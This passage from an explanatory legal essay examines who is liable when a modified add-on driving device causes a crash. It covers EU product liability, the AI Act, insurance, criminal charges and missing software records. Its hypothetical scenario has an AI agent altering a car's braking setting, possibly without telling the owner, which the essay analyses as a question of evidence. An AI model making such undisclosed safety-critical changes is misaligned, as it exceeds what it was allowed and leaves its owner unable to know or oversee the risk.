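Carl benefits most from the rules on sharing liability. He can claim the full amount from any company liable for the same damage, and Anna's carelessness does not reduce it. A company cannot limit its liability to him by contract, and warnings cannot make a defective product safe. The introduction gives a machine user's lack of concentration as an example of foreseeable misuse.

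If the seller is outside the EU, Carl can also claim from the importer or the seller's authorised representative. If neither exists, he can claim from a company that stores and ships the goods. When a buyer orders one device directly from abroad, there may be nobody in the EU to sue.

### Three related EU laws

Carl has to prove that the product was defective, but a court will presume that it was if he shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent his kind of injury. Other EU laws therefore affect liability by setting those rules.

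| Law | When it applies | Main duties that matter here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited weaknesses since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Makers of connected products must fix security weaknesses, normally for at least five years | Medical devices, cars and perhaps add-on car parts |
| AI Act | In stages since February 2025. For AI in regulated products, August 2027 in the original text, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone to as late as August 2028 | High-risk systems must keep logs and allow human oversight | Most duties do not apply directly to cars |
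| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Machines must identify their safety-related software and record changes to it | Cars and other road vehicles |

These laws also have rules for those who modify products. Under the Machinery Regulation, a joinery business takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the safety assessment, if it changes its saw's software in a way that creates a new hazard and therefore requires new protective measures. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

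The Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Carl's claim against Anna herself therefore depends on national law. German law helps him, because he doesn't have to prove fault to hold a car's keeper liable for injuries the car causes.

### Criminal liability

Prosecutors usually base charges on how the person drove, not on the software. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023. The driver in the Louisiana comma crash also faces homicide charges, over alleged drug-driving. Anna could be charged for reading a message at the wheel, and the fork and the agent would only be context for that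 charge.

Some countries also punish the modification itself, even if it causes no harm. South Korean police referred Tesla owners to prosecutors for unlocking a feature. In Germany, a car loses its operating permit if the owner alters it in a way likely to endanger other road users, and using it on the road is then illegal.

The agent makes the owner's state of mind harder to prove. Serious charges often require proof that the driver knew of a danger and ignored it. If the agent changed the braking without telling Anna, she did not know of the danger. If she approved the agent's request without reading it, a prosecutor could argue that she chose not to know. A permission request that describes the consequence of a change would be useful evidence, for her or against her.

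### Insurers

European motor insurance largely solves Carl's problem before any court looks at the software. EU law requires cover of at least €1.3 million for each injured person, or €6.45 million for each accident. Insurers may not refuse to pay an injured third party because the driver broke technical rules on the car's condition. Anna's insurer must pay Carl and may then try to recover some of the money from Anna or, under the new directive, from the seller or the AI provider.

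Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 specifically addresses altered software. When a self-driving car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays first. The policy may exclude the owner's own injuries if they result from software changes that the policy prohibits or from failing to install a safety-critical update. The insurer still compensates bystanders but can then reclaim money from the owner. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has classed as self-driving, so it does not apply to a Level 2 device such as Anna's.

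Insurance cover is more limited in the US. An owner who hides a modification when applying for a policy may lose the policy, although many states still make the insurer pay an innocent victim up to the legal minimum for coverage. Insurers have little crash data for pricing the risk of add-on driving software.

Business insurance is changing too. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An advertisement to German insurance brokers, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), warns that the new product liability law may leave gaps in companies' existing policies. Its publisher wants brokers to sell new insurance, but the warning is reasonable for a small software firm that has never been liable without fault.

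### When nobody knows which version was running

Now suppose investigators can't be sure which software Anna's car was running, because the crash destroyed the device and she had been switching between the seller's release and two versions of Ben's fork. From her messages, experts estimate a 40% chance that it was the seller's release, 35% that it was Ben's older version and 25% that it was his newer one.

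American courts normally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. None of the three versions is even 50% likely to have been the one running, so any claim that depends on the version fails, even though one of them was certainly running. Courts have occasionally helped victims in this position. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit the plaintiff. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not fired that shot. This reasoning works only if every defendant was at fault, and if only one of the three versions had the flaw, the other developers did nothing wrong.

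Records are often missing. The problems that the NTSB listed after the Ford BlueCruise crashes included the lack of any federal requirement to record data on partial automation. Companies must send crash reports to NHTSA, but Consumer Reports has complained that they may claim confidentiality for the software version, the operating conditions and the description of the crash. Carl could ask a court to order disclosure, but only of records that exist. In the *Benavides* case, Tesla said it could not find crash data, so the victims' lawyers had to hire an expert, who recovered it from the car's computer.

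The EU directive makes it somewhat easier for claimants to prove a defect. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence or if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect was likely.

Each presumption still applies only to a defendant whose product was in use. A seller that never recorded which software its devices ran has no log to withhold, and no EU rule clearly requires the maker of an add-on driving device to keep one. New cars sold in the EU carry event recorders that store speed and braking in the seconds around a crash, but these do not identify the software on a separate device. Keeping poor records may therefore protect the seller. The Machinery Regulation will remove that advantage for workshop machines, but no equivalent rule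 covers Anna's car.

### Three ways to assign liability

One approach is to hold whoever can change or stop the software liable for its failures. The EU directive comes closest to this. A manufacturer that can still send updates stays liable for defects that its software introduces later, and for missing safety updates. This gives the people best able to prevent harm a reason to do so. But the rule leaves a gap once Anna installs the fork, because only Ben controls that code and he is exempt. It also gives sellers a reason to give up control, since a company that checks forks and blocks dangerous ones takes on more liability than one that lets anything run, even though the first is safer.

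*Liability follows the last modifier.* This rule is easy to explain and fair to a manufacturer whose product somebody else has changed. But the last modifier is often a private person with no money. The rule can also make the wrong person liable, since a fork that changes only the colours on the screen would inherit liability for the original network, though the directive's exception for unaffected parts corrects that. When the agent changed the braking option, the last modifier was presumably Anna, who had authorised it. She could not have judged the change, yet the provider, which could have tested the agent, would pay nothing. The rule is also hard to apply when nobody knows which version was running, because the last modifier is then unknown.

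*Insurance or a fund pays first.* Carl receives his money without having to show whose code caused the harm. EU countries already have guarantee funds that compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles, and New Zealand's public accident scheme covers injuries regardless of fault. The new directive allows, but does not require, national funds for victims who have nobody to sue, preferably without public money.

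The cost would be modest. If add-on driving devices caused five serious crashes a year at $1 million each, a levy of about $167 a year on each of the 30,000 devices in NHTSA's investigation would cover them. But a fund by itself gives nobody a reason to write safer software. An insurer can restore that incentive by recovering its payments from whoever was at fault, though it then also needs to know the software version. By then, at least, Carl has his money and the dispute is between companies. A motor fund would not help a worker injured by a modified saw or a child overdosed by a home-built insulin system.

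A fund works best alongside a rule that makes somebody keep the records. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that liability for agents depends on being able to see what they did. Lawmakers could presume that a device was running its seller's own software unless the seller can show otherwise. The seller would then have a strong reason to log each version and each change an agent made, and to store the log where a crash would not destroy it. This presumption would be unfair to a seller whose customer deliberately erased the log, so the seller should be able to recover its costs from that customer.

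The presumption would also push sellers to refuse forks, because a device that runs only signed software leaves no dispute about which software was running. 汽车商业评论 expects comma to face this choice. Tighter control over versions would make crashes easier to trace, but it would take away the freedom to modify the software, which drew many of comma's users. A law could reduce this pressure by clearing sellers of liability if they accept forks but record them and keep their own limits on steering and braking in force.
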